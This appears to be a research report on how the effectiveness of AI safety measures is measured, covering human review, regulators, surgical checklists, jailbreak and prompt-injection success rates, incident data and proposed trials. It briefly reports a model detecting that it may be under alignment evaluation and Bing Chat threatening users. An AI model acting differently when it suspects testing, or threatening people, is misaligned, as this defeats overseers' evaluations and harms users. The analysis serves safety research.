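| Stand-in | An official's presence signals that someone has considered human values |
| Friction | A required signature slows the closure of thousands of accounts |
| "Warm body" | A rule preserves someone's job |
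| Interface | A clerk helps an applicant use the system |

A reviewer who misses most errors may still explain a decision well or treat an applicant with respect. Some arguments for human judges don't depend on accuracy. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, discusses the view that in a democracy anyone who dispenses justice should be subject to the law they apply, which software cannot be.

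This reply answers the claim that human involvement is worthless if people catch few errors, but it doesn't justify a policy that is meant to catch errors and fails. The roles can also conflict. A person whose main function is to be accountable may become what Elish calls a crumple zone, and a clerk who can explain a refusal but not change it may leave the applicant feeling worse. Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole system of people and machines. That could mean a limit on cases per hour for the corrective role and a right to a meeting for the dignitary role.

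### Financial regulators reconsider

In May 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board questioned whether checking individual outputs was an adequate way to govern AI. They thought it more important to keep someone accountable for the whole process (Alexander, 2026). Some banks and insurers had already taken a similar view at meetings with the Bank in late 2025, where several participants favoured more testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do (Bank of England, 2026). In June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that having a person in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic" (Seers, 2026).

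Other regulators were asking for more human attention at the same time. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority was working with national authorities to ensure bankers adequately oversaw processes handled by AI. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance in October called for more intensive human oversight of riskier uses, with clear triggers for when an AI agent must seek approval. The Board also dropped its draft advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason as people do.

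These positions are more compatible than they sound. A bank can let an agent answer routine questions unsupervised and still require two people to approve any payment above a set value, a control included in the June draft. People would then see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would matter. The approach depends on setting the triggers well, because a fraudster who learns the limit can keep each payment below it.

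### The surgical checklist in Ontario

A measure that worked in a trial may not bring the same benefits once it is mandatory. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams paused at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%.

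Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported almost universal use. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital introduced its checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change, and the complication rate barely changed.

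One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations. Another is that Ontario's hospitals had less to gain. In the pilot, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at hospitals in poorer countries. In richer countries they fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The pilot also had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed to its results. The Ontario study could also have missed a real benefit, because its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase.

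Evidence from South Carolina fits the first explanation best. Fourteen hospitals there volunteered for and completed a programme that helped teams adapt the checklist and practise using it. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at those hospitals but did not fall at the state's other hospitals. The hospitals that volunteered may have been better run or keener to improve, so the comparison does not prove that the programme saved lives.

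A law that requires someone to approve AI outputs could produce a record like Ontario's, with nearly every box ticked. Regulators could check whether reviewers are examining the outputs by asking how many planted errors they catch, as well as how many outputs they sign.

| Pair of measures | Effect of the first on the second | Tested or argued? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and review of the cases it flags | Strengthens | Calculated from error rates; the effect of rarity tested in image searches |
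| Earlier check and review of the cases it passes | Weakens attention | Tested with a robot and circuit boards; little evidence for generative AI |
| Failure reports and classifiers | Strengthens, if the reports are accurate | One design change at Anthropic; otherwise argued |
| Duty to keep logs and liability | Strengthens | Argued |
| Token review and the rule on "solely" automated decisions | Weakens | Seen in court cases; frequency unknown |
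| Blaming the reviewer and the company's own safeguards | Weakens | Argued from accidents |
| Provider's checks and deployer's checks | Weakens if each relies on the other | Argued |
| Legal mandate and a checklist that worked in a pilot | Unclear | Studied in surgery; the explanation is disputed |

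## How is effectiveness measured, and where is the evidence thin?

Most studies of AI safety measures use a proxy for harm, such as the share of test attacks that a safeguard blocks, because nobody keeps a complete record of the people AI systems have harmed. More complete records may still not show whether a safety measure works. Hospitals record deaths after surgery, yet researchers in Ontario who counted deaths across more than 200,000 operations could not tell whether surgical checklists saved lives.

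### Blocked attacks and prevented injuries

The number of people a system harms depends on three quantities:

harms = N × m × h

The expected number of harmful cases is N × m × h, where N is the number of dangerous cases, m is the share of them that get past every safeguard, and h is the chance that such a case hurts someone. Most tests measure only m. Cutting m from 10% to 5% halves the harm if N and h stay the same, but not if attackers respond by trying twice as often. Some attackers may also move to a weaker model, and the harm they do there will not appear in the provider's figures.

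British government experts took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the older of two leading systems and hours in the newer one, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls a roughly 40-fold improvement. Making experts work harder is useful, but it does not reduce harm by the same factor, because one person who finds a jailbreak can share it with thousands, and many people with bad intentions would give up on either system within five minutes.

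A safeguard can also look strong or weak depending on whether testers count attackers' success per try or over several tries. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, reviews developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, that is about 7% per try, so a company could truthfully publish either number.

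The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and in real use. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, stay the same while people keep finding new uses for a system. Red teams, whose members attack a system to find its weaknesses, can adapt to it, but their results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they get, so finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. Models may also detect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

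### Incident counts without a denominator

Counting real incidents avoids the problems of artificial tests but creates others. If one hospital reports 30 wrong doses in 300,000 AI-drafted replies and another reports ten in 20,000, the first has three times as many errors but only a fifth of the error rate. Public incident databases record errors but not the total number of replies, so they can't be used to calculate that rate. Ezell and colleagues note that these databases are voluntary and mostly rely on public information, which rarely includes the logs an investigator would need to find the cause. Voluntary reporting also means that a hospital that encourages staff to report mistakes can look worse than one where staff keep quiet.

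The absence of incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A hospital that has sent 30,000 replies without incident can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 10,000 causes an injury, and only if it would have noticed an injury. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. If every launch carried the same risk, nine successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

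### What companies publish, and how fast products change

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues write that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, which other developers could have learned from.

Selective publication can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose a company tests 20 useless safeguards, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, and if the company publishes only its successes, readers won't know about the other tests. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering a trial before it starts, as Qazi and colleagues did for their study of warning cues. An AI company could register its safeguard tests in the same way.

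Products also change before a study can finish. A hospital that begins a year-long study of its drafting assistant may have a different model by the third month. Bengio and colleagues cite the pace of development as one reason researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions and collect systematic data. They conclude that how well current measures prevent harm is often uncertain and varies over time and between uses.

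That judgement carries some weight because of how the series is made. Outside specialists commented on early drafts of the 2026 edition, followed by a panel with members from more than 30 countries and international bodies, and by companies and campaign groups, though the writers kept the final say. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research published before December 2025, so it cannot supply data that nobody has collected. It notes, for example, that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the developer releases a model.

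### What 76 experts expected to work

When outcome data are missing, researchers can ask experts what they expect. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that providers of large models could take. The experts rated each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The table gives the share who agreed, strongly or somewhat, that a measure would effectively reduce each risk.

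| Measure | Agreement across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the company tests | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filters on requests and answers | 51–84% |

Some of the ratings make sense. Filters scored highest against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and lowest against damage to democracy, probably because instructions for a weapon are easier to recognise than a misleading political message.

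Agreement of 91% means that nine in ten experts expected a measure to help. It doesn't measure how much harm the measure would prevent, which could be less than 5%. The experts also rated each measure on the assumption that the law requires it, companies carry it out well and competent regulators oversee it. New York's hiring law met the first condition but did badly on the others. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry, where people might know more about what goes wrong in practice. Experts who have read the same few papers can also make the same mistake, so 76 opinions may amount to far fewer independent ones.

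The top three measures in the table mainly produce information, so their benefit depends on someone acting on it. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's staff had an alert but did not stop the test. The survey is most useful for deciding which measures researchers should test first.

### What 9,705 news articles record

Popchanovska and colleagues studied how organisations, courts and regulators responded to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three public incident collections, with one news article for each. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list the responses each article described and then sort them into 32 types, with up to five types per entry. The model found responses in 6,902 entries, nine of which were removed because of a formatting error.

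Investigations, the most common type, appeared in about a third of the remaining 6,893 entries. Depending on the collection, 34% to 45% of entries included action by a court, the police or a regulator. Only 3% to 4% included a public denial or refusal to act, but this is probably an underestimate because journalists have little to report when a company stays silent.

The sorting seems reasonably consistent. Two people labelled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's labels, and the model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's matched each other. The bigger limitation is the reliance on news coverage. Journalists are more likely to report a lawsuit than an engineer retraining a classifier, so the figures cannot show how common each response is. Some incidents also appear in more than one collection.

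The figures also cannot show which responses worked. In 2023, after a data breach, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and restored the service that spring. A researcher can classify the order and the block, but cannot judge their effect without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Comparing companies that withdrew a product with those that did not would also be misleading, because a company is more likely to withdraw a product after a severe failure. Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies kept the promises journalists reported, and they leave effectiveness to later research.

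### How much evidence should a law need?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people without protection.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that lawmakers should require strong evidence of risk before adopting rules that are hard to reverse or that commit society heavily. Supporters of this approach want governments to concentrate on marginal risk, which is the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. In the meantime, they favour testing before release, more disclosure by large companies, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who attack a model in good faith. Some propose agreeing in advance how to respond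 if particular evidence appears, so that people who disagree about whether it will appear can still agree on the plan.

Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article because they think demanding a high standard of proof can prevent the evidence from ever becoming available. Companies hold much of the relevant information and can keep it private. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, such as whether a model insults a group, and may neglect subtler bias in how it describes that group. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

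Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For food companies, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which usually cost less and produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and records of how a company would shut a system down. Another would allow courts to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which none of the seven jurisdictions they examined allowed in February 2025.

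In response to the objection that requiring paperwork now will lead to bans later, Casper and colleagues argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that a ban was necessary. They add that a democracy should not avoid such information.

In practice the two camps want many of the same things. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, saying the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. California's current law consists largely of process rules, such as requirements to publish a safety framework and report incidents.

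Process rules do not always produce good evidence. New York's hiring law, for example, produced few audits, and many of those were incomplete. A government can learn from such a rule only if it specifies what companies must measure and then checks that they do.

Disagreements are harder to resolve when they concern burdensome restrictions on dangers that are plausible but that nobody has observed. It helps to ask which mistake would be easier to correct. A legislature can repeal a reporting duty, so modest evidence may be enough to justify one. Delaying a useful model deprives the people it would have helped, which is a reason to require stronger evidence. But a developer cannot take back published weights, so waiting for proof of danger before restricting their release could be an irreversible mistake.

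### The evidence for each family of measure

The table below describes the best evidence so far for each family. It separates human review from other organisational processes because researchers have studied human review differently.

| Family | Best study design so far | Outcome measured | Field data? | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | Training matched models with and without a safeguard; repeated attacks by experts | Test answers; attacks blocked; time to break in | Some, mostly from providers | Whether fewer people come to harm |
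| Human review | Randomised trials and experiments with planted errors | Errors caught; quality of decisions | Little on errors missed with generative AI | Miss rates in ordinary work |
| Operational processes | Runs with and without checkpoints; detailed investigations of failures | Flawed results; sequence of events | Yes, but mainly about failures | How often a process prevents a failure |
| Governance inside companies | Reviews by outsiders with access to staff and records | Whether a company's claims and conduct hold up | From a handful of companies | Comparison with similar companies that lack the measure |
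| Transparency and labelling | Randomised experiments with readers; test uploads to platforms | Belief in a claim; share of posts with a label | Yes, on whether labels appear | Effect on deception outside experiments |
| Law | Searches for required documents; repeat inspections by a second agency | Visible compliance | Yes, for a few laws | Whether the people a law protects are better off |

None of these designs measures injuries as its main outcome. The Swedish breast-screening trial came closest, by counting cancers found between screenings, but its AI was not generative. Two kinds of study could provide some of the missing evidence without exposing anyone to extra risk.

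### A staggered rollout of a dose check

Suppose a hospital group with 12 clinics wants to add an automatic dose check to its AI-drafted replies. It could randomly divide the clinics into four groups of three and switch on the check in one group every two months, a design medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. If it switched the check on everywhere at once and compared errors before and after, it could not separate the check's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same month.

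| Clinics | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 | Months 7–8 | Months 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Off | On | On | On | On |
| Group B | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| Group C | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| Group D | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

Every clinic would eventually get the check, which would make the study easier to defend to staff and patients. Throughout the ten months, pharmacists would read a random sample of sent replies that mention a dose, without knowing whether the check had been on, and count the wrong ones.

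Suppose errors in group A fall from 12 to 6 per 1,000 sampled replies when its check is switched on. Over the same months, errors at the clinics still waiting for the check fall from 12 to 10 because the supplier has improved the model. The estimated effect of the check is then (12 − 6) − (12 − 10), or 4 fewer errors per 1,000 replies. A simple before-and-after comparison of group A would have given 6.

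Sampling sent replies also measures the check and the physician together. If physicians read less carefully because they trust the check, the sample will include the errors they miss. The hospital should also record false alarms and the time physicians spend on each reply.

The supplier could spoil the study by changing the check halfway through. The hospital can ask the supplier to keep one version running for ten months, or at least store the version number with every draft so that analysts can separate the results. Physicians who work at several clinics could also carry habits from one to another. Twelve clinics would be too few to detect an effect on injuries. If one reply in 100,000 leads to a serious injury, even a simple trial would need about 4.7 million replies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the check had halved the rate.

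### Planted errors in a bank's live reviews

Planting errors makes rare events common enough to study. The Irish bank whose credit officers sign AI-drafted decisions could use this method to test Ghanem's recommendation that reviewers form their own view before reading the AI's answer. It would randomly assign half its officers to write down a provisional decision from the applicant's file before opening the draft, while the other half would review drafts as usual.

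Software would insert an error, such as a missed payment that never happened, into about one draft in 100. The bank should copy these errors from ones the model has made on old applications. If an officer signed a refusal containing a planted error, the software would stop it before it reached the applicant, reveal the error and return the original draft for a proper review. Officers would know that the bank was planting errors but not when. The bank would also have to promise not to use the results to discipline officers, or they might change how they work only during the study.

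To estimate how many planted errors each group needs, the bank can use the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors the two groups catch. The number 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If officers normally catch 60% of errors and the bank wants to detect a rise to 70%, n is about 353.

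That figure assumes that the results for each error are independent, but a careful officer will catch most errors and a careless one few. With ten planted errors per officer and a correlation of 0.1 between one officer's results, the bank has to multiply n by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. It then needs about 671 errors per group, or 68 officers in each group and 136 altogether. The study would take about ten weeks, because an officer who reviews 20 drafts a day would meet ten planted errors in 50 working days. Detecting a rise of five points instead of ten would take roughly four times as many officers. A small lender would have to run the study jointly with other lenders.

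The bank should also count needless corrections. It should have specialists recheck a random sample of ordinary signed decisions, because officers who know about the planted errors may be more alert than usual, and those errors cover only the kinds of mistake the bank already knows the model makes.
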